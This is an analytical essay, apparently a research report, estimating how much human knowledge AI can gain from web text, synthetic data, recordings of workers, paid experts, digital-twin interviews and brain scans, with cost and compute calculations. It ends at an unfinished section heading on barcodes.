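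In an earlier version of this forecast, published in 2022, the group wrongly expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. In their 2024 summary, Villalobos and colleagues explain that they had underestimated the supply, because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be better training material than books and scientific papers, and because repeating text does little harm.

The newer forecast also looks too early. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and DeepSeek used 32 trillion two years later, an increase of about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training set would reach 300 trillion tokens around 2032. This trend is based on only two models from different companies, and some of the biggest developers do not publish the size of their training sets.

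Developers nevertheless act as if good text were scarce. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the web, and *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028. AI companies have been buying second-hand books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese report from July 2026.

Researchers have meanwhile found ways to get more out of each token. Web text grows by 3% a year while the computing used for training quadruples, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). The paper's best recipe, which combines several models and discourages each from memorising, did as well as a standard recipe would with five times as much text. The experiments used only 200 million tokens, so the gain might differ at full scale.

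Another option is synthetic text, which a model writes for other models to learn from. The supply is practically unlimited, and OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024. But a model that trains repeatedly on the output of earlier models tends to lose rare facts and unusual phrasing (The AI Downside, *Model Collapse*, 2026). Developers may now take in such text by accident, since about one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation (Jassem, *Creeping AI*, 2026). Research described in Caswell's *The internet is full of AI slop* (2026) suggests that even tiny amounts of real human text may prevent the damage.

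Synthetic text works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. In those fields, a model can discover things no person knew. But synthetic text that rewrites what people wrote cannot recover human knowledge they left out.

### The Direct Approach

Besides text, a model needs enough computing power to learn from it. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a way to put an upper limit on how much it needs. They and their colleagues at Epoch AI called this method the Direct Approach. It assumes that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a human's, the model is at least as competent as the human. Perfect imitation would take infinite computing power, so they ask how much text the expert has to read before recognizing that a model wrote it.

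Picture a judge who reads a text one token at a time, starting with even odds that a person or a model wrote it. If the first word is twice as likely to come from a person, the second three times and the third twice, the odds are now 12 to 1. A judge who wanted odds of 10 to 1 can stop there. Usually the evidence wavers, but on average each token moves it by the divergence, the part of the loss that training can reduce. Real judges miss many of the clues, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence from each token by a slowdown factor, s. For a judge who wants odds of r to 1, this gives

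length in tokens ≈ s × log2(r) ÷ (L − E)

where L is the model's loss and E is the entropy of human writing, both in bits per token.

The remaining step is to predict the loss from the computing used. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula, or scaling law, to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Liu finds that when a total number of operations, C, is split in the best way between a larger model and more text, the gap L − E is about 1,540 ÷ C^0.154 bits.

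GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, which makes the gap about 0.2 bits per token. Odds of 10 to 1 require 3.3 bits of evidence, so a perfect judge would need 17 tokens. A judge with a slowdown of 10 would need 170, or roughly 150 words. Doubling that length takes nearly 100 times as much computing. A 4,000-word scientific paper is 27 times as long and would take over two billion times as much computing, about 5 × 10^34 operations. Liu estimated that this would cost 200 years of world output, assuming that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train. He concluded that the first human-level AI would not be just a bigger GPT, and that whole-brain emulation would probably take less time than building a GPT that large.

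The price was far too high, partly because the scaling law had the wrong constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the original data from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the DeepMind team's software had stopped before reaching the best fit, and that rounding in the paper had made matters worse. With the corrected constants, the gap is about 3,900 ÷ C^0.178. The computing needed for the 4,000-word paper, at odds of 10 to 1, becomes:

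| Judge's slowdown | Operations, original constants | Operations, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 10^34 | 2 × 10^32 |
| 50 | 2 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^28 |
| 250 | 4 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 |

The correction alone reduces Liu's price from 200 years of world output to about one year. The slowdown matters even more, but its value is unknown. The median estimate in a poll of Epoch AI's staff was 53. Liu got 5 to 14 from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether they had been talking to a human. They guessed correctly 60–70% of the time. Neither estimate comes from the better experiment that Barnett and Besiroglu had proposed, in which trained volunteers uncover a text word by word and earn rewards for deciding quickly and accurately.

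All these numbers are upper limits, because a machine can do a job well without doing it the way a person would. For example, a program can play excellent Go with moves that no human would choose. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere (2023) stresses that the method therefore forecasts the most computing that might be needed, and only if the scaling law continues to hold.

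The table also assumes an unlimited supply of new text. With the corrected constants and 300 trillion tokens, the gap never falls below 0.015 bits per token, no matter how large the model is. A judge with a slowdown of 10 would catch even an infinitely large model after about 2,200 tokens, less than half the length of the paper. This ceiling is very uncertain, since the models behind the formula were trained on at most 500 billion tokens each. Xu and colleagues found that the formula fits poorly when models see the same text many times, because a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones.

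Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combined the method with trends in spending, chips and algorithms. It gave a 57% chance that AI capable of changing the world as much as the industrial revolution would arrive by 2030, with a median of 2029. That date is still ahead, but AI systems can already solve famous open problems in mathematics without first having to write indistinguishably from mathematicians. Developers took a shortcut by following imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Liu was right that progress would require more than a bigger GPT, but the addition turned out to be much easier to find than a way to emulate a brain.

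### What nobody wrote down

Goertzel was right about knowledge that many people share. In a few years, language models learned most of what encyclopedias, textbooks and web forums contain, while Cyc's staff spent four decades typing in 30 million assertions. Mahoney's figure of 7 bits per second still applies to knowledge that no one has written down.

No one seems to have measured how much that is, but the text estimates give a rough limit. At four characters per token and one bit per character, the indexed web holds at most 2 × 10^15 bits. Divided among 8 billion people, that is 250,000 bits each, or about seven hours of talk. If 1% of a person's billion bits is theirs alone, the web could hold at most 2.5% of those 10 million private bits, even if it contained nothing else. Adding closed platforms and private messages raises the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, or 1.5 million bits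 per person, which would still leave out at least 85% of private knowledge.

The answer depends heavily on that 1%. If only 0.1% of what people know is private, all of it could in principle fit in the larger collection. The count also leaves out email, company files and paper archives. But most of what people write is about things others know too, so the actual share of private knowledge that has been written down is probably well below these limits.

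Developers cannot easily use private text. Villalobos and colleagues point out that training on people's messages would be a grave violation of their privacy, and that rival companies hold the text in separate collections. Even using all of it would delay the shortage of training text by only about a year and a half.

Some knowledge that people used to publish is now going into private conversations with AI. Programmers once posted over 200,000 new questions a month on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, the number had fallen below 50,000, according to 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026). Programmers still find solutions to their problems, but they post fewer of them where every AI developer can collect them.

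The economist Samuel Hammond is more hopeful about text. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Samuel Hammond on AGI and Institutional Disruption*, he argues that because brains produced the text, training a model to reproduce it indirectly emulates the brain and can recover some of the brain's internal representations. His argument is plausible for ways of thinking that leave traces in millions of documents. But this training would not recover a particular person's memories, because a model can match the average writer almost perfectly while containing no information about most individuals.

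Tacit knowledge is harder still to get from text. A model can read every cycling manual, but the people who wrote them could not put into words how they keep their balance. Goertzel's own example, face recognition, shows the same limitation. The software learned from photographs and could hardly have learned from written descriptions, because few people can describe even a close friend's face well enough for a stranger to pick it out of a crowd.

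## Learning by recording people

Recordings can capture skills that people cannot describe. Someone who files expense claims every month makes hundreds of small choices about what to check and where to click, and could not list most of them afterwards. Software can log these choices without anyone stopping work to teach the machine, so a company can record people all day at little extra cost.

Most companies that record people want to capture a skill and do not care whose it is. Some researchers and startups want to build a digital twin, a model based on records of one person and meant to answer or act as that person would. A twin is much harder to build because all the records must come from or be about that one person, whereas thousands of people can supply examples of the same skill.

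### From a recording to a skill

Suppose a company wants a program that can file expense claims. It first installs software that saves every click and keystroke, with an image of the screen at that moment. Next, a person or another model cuts the recording into tasks and labels each with its goal, such as claiming a $40 train fare, and whether it succeeded. The labels matter because the right click depends on the goal as well as on what the screen shows.

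A model then learns to imitate the recordings by predicting the person's next action from the goal, the screen and the actions so far, just as a language model learns to predict the next word in a text.

A model trained only by imitation is unreliable on long tasks. If it picks the right action 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, it will finish a task of 100 actions only 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9%, it would finish 90% of the time. In practice, many mistakes can be corrected, but skilled workers rarely make the mistakes a half-trained model makes, so their recordings rarely show how to recover from them.

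Developers therefore follow imitation with practice, using reinforcement learning. The model attempts the task many times on a copy of the real software, a checking program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions from high-scoring attempts more likely. This way, the model can learn to recover from its own mistakes and may find methods that nobody recorded. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that a practice copy of one website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Three hundred would cost about $6 million. Developers can reuse the copies for later models, and they feed logs of earlier attempts back into training. People still have to think of the tasks and decide what counts as success.

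### Meta records its staff

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it was installing software on their computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. The purpose was to build AI agents that can do work tasks on their own, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that the software also took occasional screenshots.

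Meta's explanation was that its models were good at research and coding but still lacked some basic computer skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Recordings are a reasonable way to teach such skills, since people rarely write publicly about how they use a dropdown menu.

The programme quickly ran into trouble, as Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports. Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition to scrap the programme. They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared they were training their replacements. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time during sensitive tasks. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data,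 including private conversations. Meta had paused the programme by 22 June, when Washenko reported the pause in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026), and it was still suspended two months later. Meta has not explained how it used the data or whether it trained any model on them, so no measured gain is available.

The dispute also shows how consent affects the extraction rate. A half-hour pause in six hours of computer work loses only 8% of the recording time, but the missing tasks may be the hardest to find elsewhere. A critic quoted by LeadDev expects employees to do most of their real computer work on other devices, so the company would record only what they don't mind showing. Meta has indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme resumed. If one person in ten agreed, collecting the same number of hours would take ten times as long. Limiting the programme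 to the United States also reduces the number of people recorded, and privacy law would make it harder to run in Europe.

### Paying experts

AI companies also pay people to produce examples of work that the models do badly. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer difficult questions that each took about two hours. One question required people to list ways to study genetic variants in stretches of DNA that control genes, give the strengths and weaknesses of each, and recommend how to test thousands of variants for under $50,000. OpenAI used the answers to help its models handle similar questions from customers.

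At those rates an answer costs about $200. A 1,000-word answer contains 5,000 bits, at five bits a word, so the expert supplies 0.7 bits per second at 4 cents a bit. This is faster and cheaper than Cyc, the hand-built store of common-sense facts, which gained 0.1 bits per second at 14 cents a bit. It is still less than a tenth of the speed of ordinary talk, because the expert spends most of the two hours thinking. A billion bits would cost $40 million at this price, so it only makes sense to buy knowledge that many people will use.

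The business is nevertheless large. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for this work, advertises an average rate of $90 an hour and payments of more than $4 million a day. If all that money goes to experts at the average rate, it pays for about 44,000 hours of work a day, or 22 working years of 2,000 hours each.

Mercor also works with other companies on tests made of professional tasks. On 1,749 legal tasks written by attorneys, the best score listed is 27.4%, by Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The same model scores 71.5% on an accounting test. The legal test may simply be marked more strictly. Neither score can be used to measure how much a model gained from expert data, since developers improve many other things between models.

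Buying records of past work can be faster than commissioning new work. Mercor offers to help businesses sell the records they already generate, after software masks more than 60 kinds of identifying detail. A firm where 100 people have worked for 20 years could, in an afternoon, hand over the surviving files from 2,000 working years. But a finished contract doesn't show which drafts the lawyer rejected or why, so old files contain less about how people work than a recording would.

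### Ten thousand years of practice

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimated that a model would need about 10,000 years of task time if developers used as much computing power for reinforcement learning as they use for learning from text. Task time is the time people would take to do the same tasks.

They started from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that practised on about 600,000 mathematics problems. If a person needs five minutes for each problem, that is 3 million minutes, or nearly six years of work without a break. R1's practice took about 6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. The largest training runs on text took about 1,000 times as many, so

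6 years × (6 × 10^26 ÷ 6 × 10^23) = 6,000 years

which they rounded up to about 10,000, stressing that only the order of magnitude was likely to be right. These are years of 24-hour days, so 10,000 of them contain about 88 million hours, or 44,000 working years.

The calculation assumes that a model attempts each task about as many times as R1 did. If it makes ten times as many attempts, a tenth as many tasks would use the same computing power, and the estimate falls to 600 years. If the mathematics problems would take a person 15 minutes each, the estimate rises to 18,000 years.

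Barnett and colleagues have a commercial interest in the answer. Their startup, Mechanize, develops virtual work environments and training data, and will sell more of them if AI companies believe they need thousands of years' worth. But the arithmetic is easy to check, and the result doesn't make the method look especially good. They doubt that this much practice would be enough to automate all labour, because a model could become excellent at writing software to a precise specification and still be poor at management or open-ended planning.

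Nobody has to spend 10,000 years doing the tasks, either. Barnett and colleagues suggest having models rebuild existing programs from detailed specifications, with a computer checking whether each copy behaves like the original. Thousands of years of past programming could become practice material without anyone repeating the work, although writing good tests still takes a lot of engineering. There is no similar shortcut for negotiating a lease or calming an angry customer, because people have to judge the result.

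They expected practice on this scale to produce a jump in general ability like the one that came with GPT-3, the 2020 language model that could do many tasks from a few examples. The essay *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* is sceptical of such expectations. It counts perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend in AI, large-scale deep learning and possibly large-scale training on text. It says the growth of reinforcement learning led to progress only somewhat above trend in 2025. The leading AI companies do not publish how much task time they train on, so outsiders cannot tell how close they have come to 10,000 years.

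### How long the recording would take

If people had to supply all 88 million hours by working in front of recording software, the time would be

days = hours needed ÷ (workers × usable hours per worker per day)

With 10,000 workers each providing six usable hours a day, the company would collect 60,000 hours a day and need about 1,470 working days, or just under six years. With 100,000 workers, it would need seven months. In nine weeks, about as long as Meta's programme lasted after the announcement, 10,000 workers would provide 2.6 million hours, or 3% of the total.

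But most of those hours would be repeats. Suppose that the 10,000 workers do 200,000 different tasks between them, that each task takes an hour, and that all are equally common. After n recordings, the expected number of different tasks on file is 200,000 × (1 − e^(−n/200,000)), which grows like this:

| Working days | Hours recorded | Different tasks on file | Chance that the next recording shows a new task |
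|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 52,000 | 74% |
| 5 | 300,000 | 155,000 | 22% |
| 10 | 600,000 | 190,000 | 5% |
| 20 | 1.2 million | 199,500 | 0.2% |

After a month there is almost nothing new to record, and the remaining five years and ten months would mostly repeat the same 200,000 hours.

A model learns less from repeated recordings of the same work, as its loss in bits shows. If the model assigns the worker's next action a 1% probability, seeing that action supplies 6.6 bits of information. Once the model assigns it a 90% probability, seeing it again supplies 0.15 bits, about a fortieth as much. Repeats still have some value because they show how different people do the same task, and because raising a model's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes a large difference on long tasks.

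Some tasks are rare, which is a good reason to keep recording. An emergency that each worker meets once in a 40-year career, or once in 60,000 hours at the computer, would come up about once a day among 10,000 people with the same job. If only five people had the job, the company would wait eight years on average to record it once. Recording therefore suits common occupations but is slow for specialists, whose knowledge the company may want most.

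### Work done by hand

Screen recordings don't capture manual skills such as plumbing or surgery. To teach robots these skills, developers can record workers with a camera on the head or chest that shows roughly what the worker sees. Software estimates the positions of the hands and nearby objects in each frame, and a model learns to predict the next movement. The developers then have to adapt the movements to a robot's arms and grippers, which differ from human arms and hands.

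The number of hours recorded is unlikely to be the main limit. Ego4D, a research dataset that Meta and a group of universities assembled, contains 3,670 hours of first-person video from more than 900 people wearing cameras. One person works that many hours in less than two years, and 10,000 workers with cameras could record as much in about 22 minutes.

A larger problem is that video does not capture force or touch. A video of someone tightening a pipe fitting does not show how hard they turn the wrench or how they feel the thread begin to slip. Sensors in gloves or tools can record some of these forces, but they make recording more expensive and can get in the way of the work. Robots can learn part of what is missing through practice, as AI systems do with office software, but they have to practise in real time and they break things. Developers therefore do much of the training in simulation,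 where friction and soft materials are hard to model accurately.

### Copying one person

A digital twin needs records of what makes a person different from other people. The most thorough test of this began in 2024 and is reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built twins of 1,052 adults chosen to reflect the US population in age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life story and their views on society, making up follow-up questions as it went. The participants then filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. They were paid $60 and repeated the tests two weeks later.

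To make a twin, Park and colleagues gave a language model the interview transcript and told it to imitate the person. In the current version of the study the model is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The main test was 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, after the removal of questions that overlapped too closely with the interview. People do not always give the same answer twice, so researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains. The last column of this table does the same:

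| Basis for the answer | Matches the person | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% | 84% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Full interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
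| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%, so a relative score of 87% is further from a copy than it sounds. A fairer measure is how much the records help a twin close the gap between a guess based on demographic facts and the person's own consistency. The full interview closes 47% of that gap, and the interview and surveys together close 65%.

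The interviews are also short, averaging 6,491 words per transcript, or about 32,000 bits, which is 0.003% of a billion bits. A random fifth of a transcript gives about three quarters of the improvement from the full transcript. Park and colleagues suggest that once a model has the relevant facts about someone, further details do little to change its predictions.

The twins clearly failed to predict people's choices in the economic games. When the model had both the interview and the surveys, the twins' choices differed from people's real ones by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.27 when the model had only demographic facts, and predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People who played again two weeks later differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The twins also played more rationally than the people did. One possible reason is that how people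 describe themselves in interviews may not reveal what they do when money is at stake.

### New questions for the same twins

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test using Twin-2K-500, a public collection of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. Each person spent nearly two and a half hours answering. In the original test, the digital twins scored 71.7%, or about 88% of people's own consistency, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026).

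Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. For example, if a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin was off by one step out of a possible six, so its accuracy was 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated a correlation to measure how well differences between twins matched differences between people, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

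| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All answers to 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the model's apparent knowledge of a person was knowledge of people in general. Its accuracy was only 0.002 higher with the 500 answers than with 14 demographic facts, a difference within the range of chance. The answers did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.2 means that the twins account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

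The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Park and colleagues' interviews covered many of the same areas of life as the survey questions. They counted about one question in ten whose answer was in the transcripts, and another four in ten whose answer the transcripts gave a basis for inferring. Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about things the earlier answers did not cover. The model also matters, and Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than any model Peng and colleagues could have used in 2025. When Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng and colleagues' tests, twins with interviews and surveys matched the real person 73% of the time and a generic twin 64% of the time. Twins with only demographic facts matched the generic twin more often than the person.

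Other results fit the same pattern. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) tested whether models could predict how people would rate messages meant to help them quit smoking. The models averaged 28% to 32% accuracy without personal data and reached the low to mid 40s with it, still getting more than half of the ratings wrong.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-question personality test as those people. The posts did not consistently help, and adding more did not steadily reduce the errors. The models often gave middling answers for people with extreme personalities. The study used older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so newer ones might do better. But people choose what to post, and a thousand posts about football may reveal less about someone's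 anxiety than their answer to one direct question.

### Predicting choices from choices

Recordings of people's actions might be a better guide to how they act than interviews are. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried this approach in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. To build their model, Centaur, they collected 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, wrote each experiment out as text, and trained Meta's Llama 3.1 to predict the choices. Training took about five days on a single chip.

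Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the people for testing. Centaur's average loss on those people's choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models. These losses use natural logarithms, so the models typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, 56% and 57% respectively. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better than plain Llama in tests of logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had left out of the training.

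Centaur models people in general more than any individual, although it can use a person's earlier choices to predict the next. Researchers dispute how it makes its predictions. *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* describes tests that removed the experiments' instructions or replaced them with misleading ones, such as an order to choose the letter J every time. A person following that order would press J, but Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices well. It did better than the specialised models, and better than plain Llama with the correct instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in sequences of choices that it could use without understanding the task.

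Pirolli (2025) argues in *Not Even Wrong* that this approach leads towards a model of behaviour with no cognition in it. In the terms used for brain models, Centaur is a simulation, not an emulation. This may not matter to a company that only wants to predict what customers will choose, as long as the predictions hold. But they could fail in situations unlike the recorded ones, and the results with misleading instructions suggest that this could happen without warning.

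### The diary argument

The diary example from Zanichelli and colleagues is also an argument that no such record can produce an emulation. A diary records so little of what happens in a brain that many different brains could have written the same one, and training a model on the diary cannot determine which brain did. Those brains would behave differently in situations the diary does not cover.

A record of B bits can distinguish at most 2^B possible brains. Someone who writes 1,000 words a day for 50 years produces 18 million words, or about 90 million bits. That is 9% of Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers, and one part in 44 million of the 4 × 10^15 bits needed to list the brain's connections. The second comparison overstates the shortfall, because most possible wirings would not make a working brain and a model could rule them out in advance. Nobody knows how many bits this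 would remove, but it would have to remove almost all of them for the person's writing to be enough to identify their brain.

At 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day, a record of everything a person deliberately says and does in 70 years would come to about 1.5 × 10^10 bits. This is 270,000 times too small for the list of the brain's connections, so the argument against emulation still holds. But it is 15 times Landauer's estimate of a billion bits for what a person knows, so the size of the record alone does not rule out recovering that knowledge. Recovering it is still difficult because behaviour is repetitive and much of what people remember never affects what they do while being recorded.

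A useful machine may need far less than the full state of a brain, and for skills this is largely true. A program that files expense claims doesn't need the employee's childhood memories, and it can make up for gaps in the recordings through practice, without more information about the employee. It may even become better at the task than the people it learned from, whereas a faithful copy of one of them would be no better than the original.

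The reply is weaker for copying a person. A language model already knows a lot about what people are like, so a record only has to supply how that person differs. Picking out one person among 8 billion takes just 33 bits, and two hours of talk contains a thousand times as many, but identifying a person is not the same as knowing what they know. Park and colleagues' twins did well where a few facts about someone's life made an answer likely. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. This kind of inference can't recover a childhood friend's name that the person never mentioned.

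Those details have to come from the person one at a time. If 1% of a person's billion bits is private, conveying it would take more than 300 interviews like Park and colleagues', even if every word were new to the machine. That is about four months of full-time conversation, and the interviews would still miss whatever the person could not recall when asked or preferred not to tell.

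## Scanning a brain: steps, time and cost

A brain scan would not depend on what a person can recall or chooses to tell. If synapses hold memories, a detailed enough map of someone's synapses would contain the name of a childhood friend. But the person would have to be dead, and scanning a whole brain would be an enormous task. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to show its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a whole brain.

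### From a brain to a wiring diagram

The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. To follow the fibres and find the synapses, researchers usually want images made of cubes, called voxels, that are 10 to 20 nanometres on a side, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre of brain contains 10^15 voxels.

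The first step is to fix the tissue, or preserve it chemically. Technicians pump the preservative through the brain as they kill the animal, then take the brain out and stain it. For electron microscopy, the stain is a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes the cells' membranes visible. Both staining and slicing get harder as brains get bigger. *The mind of a mouse*, a 2020 paper by Abbott and colleagues, lists uniform staining and slicing without loss among the hurdles for a whole mouse brain.

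Next, a machine with a diamond knife cuts the tissue into slices about 30 nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs each slice. The cubic millimetre of human brain produced 5,019 slices and took a year to image, according to Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created*. A whole human brain is about 93 millimetres high, so it would produce about three million slices, each as wide as the brain. In practice, technicians would first have to cut the brain into blocks.

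Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from one slice to the next. It makes split errors, where it breaks one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, where it joins two neurons into one. In the last step, proofreading, people look for these errors and correct them.

Even very accurate tracing software leaves many errors to correct. A fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart. If the software follows the fibre correctly from one image to the next 99.99% of the time, it will trace the whole fibre correctly less than 1% of the time (0.9999^50,000). At 99.999%, it will succeed 61% of the time. Some fibres are much longer, running from the top of the brain to the lower spine, and the chance of an error grows with length.

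All of this destroys the brain, and no non-destructive alternative is foreseeable. Living tissue scatters light, so light microscopes can distinguish single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Medical scanners can image the whole head but cannot resolve individual neurons. X-rays can pass through several millimetres of tissue and have resolved individual synapses, but only in dead, specially prepared samples, because the dose needed for this detail damages the tissue.

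### Electrons or light

The fastest electron microscopes scan a slice with 91 beams at once. Zanichelli and colleagues put their sustained speed at 100 to 200 million voxels per second, after allowing for downtime and changing samples. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so at the higher speed the imaging would take

5 × 10^17 voxels ÷ (2 × 10^8 voxels per second) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 80 microscope-years

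or four years with 20 microscopes. This is a projection, since nobody has yet scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution. It may also be optimistic. Elsewhere, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that scanning a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of these microscopes, based on a current project's plans, and that makes 200 to 250 microscope-years.

Electron microscopes produce grey images that show where a synapse is and how big it is, but very little about its chemistry, such as which receptors it has. Chemistry matters because it helps determine whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving neuron.

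Expansion microscopy can show both shape and chemistry. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel like the absorbent material in nappies, break down the proteins that hold the tissue together, and add water, which makes the gel swell and pull everything apart evenly. An ordinary light microscope cannot distinguish points less than about 250 nanometres apart, but if the tissue has grown 16-fold in each direction, points that were 16 nanometres apart are now about 250 nanometres apart. Fluorescent antibodies then light up chosen proteins.

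In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues used this approach, which they call LICONN, to trace the neurons in a small piece of mouse cortex. Their images had a resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth, and their tracing was about as accurate as the best work with electron microscopes. In the same tissue they labelled one protein found at excitatory synapses and another found at inhibitory ones. They also labelled a protein that reveals gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells, which are hard to find with electron microscopes.

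Other researchers have shown more than 20 proteins in one sample by staining and imaging it repeatedly. Each round takes about as long as the first, so a map with many proteins could take several times as long as a plain one. Software may reduce the number of rounds. Tavakoli and colleagues trained a model to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the shapes alone, and it was highly accurate on images it had not seen.

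LICONN is slow because the team used a standard microscope, which took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain. Another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, records voxels 56 times faster and costs $175,000 to $250,000, while an advanced electron microscope costs $0.5 million to $10 million. ExA-SPIM has imaged whole mouse brains in a day per colour, but far too coarsely to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine its speed with LICONN's detail, one microscope could image a mouse brain in about seven years.

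### What researchers have mapped so far

The first complete connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, was published in 1986. Researchers photographed slices from several worms and traced about 300 neurons by hand. According to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, this took more than ten years and cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or about $5 million in total.

| Tissue | Neurons | State of the map |
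|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | complete, 1986 |
| Female fruit fly, brain | 140,000 | complete, 2024 |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | complete, 2026 |
| Mouse cortex, 1 mm³ | 120,000 | traced by software; about 1,700 axons proofread by January 2025 |
| Human cortex, about 1 mm³ | 16,000 | traced by software; 104 neurons proofread |

Software did the first tracing of the 2024 fly brain but made millions of errors, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped*. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports that a consortium of 287 researchers and many volunteers spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting them. That is 28 minutes per neuron, compared with about 11 hours for manual tracing in an early study.

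The male fly's map also includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* gives the count as 166,700 neurons. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced the map for Google on 3 September in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, although a version had been available since 2025. Researchers have used fly maps to model circuits for feeding and grooming.

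Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron, 165 times less than the worm did in 1986. The summary sheet *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) shows the cost falling towards $1 by 2030. The cost halved about every five years between 1986 and 2024, and at that pace it would not reach $1 until the late 2050s. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to halve every 11 months.

Mammals are also harder to map than flies. Correcting the nearby branches of one large neuron from the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours, or $400 at the $10 an hour that outsourced proofreaders earn. By September 2024, people and software had made 1,046,656 edits to the map of the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, according to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, and most of the neurons in it still needed correcting.

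### Barcodes and PATHFINDER

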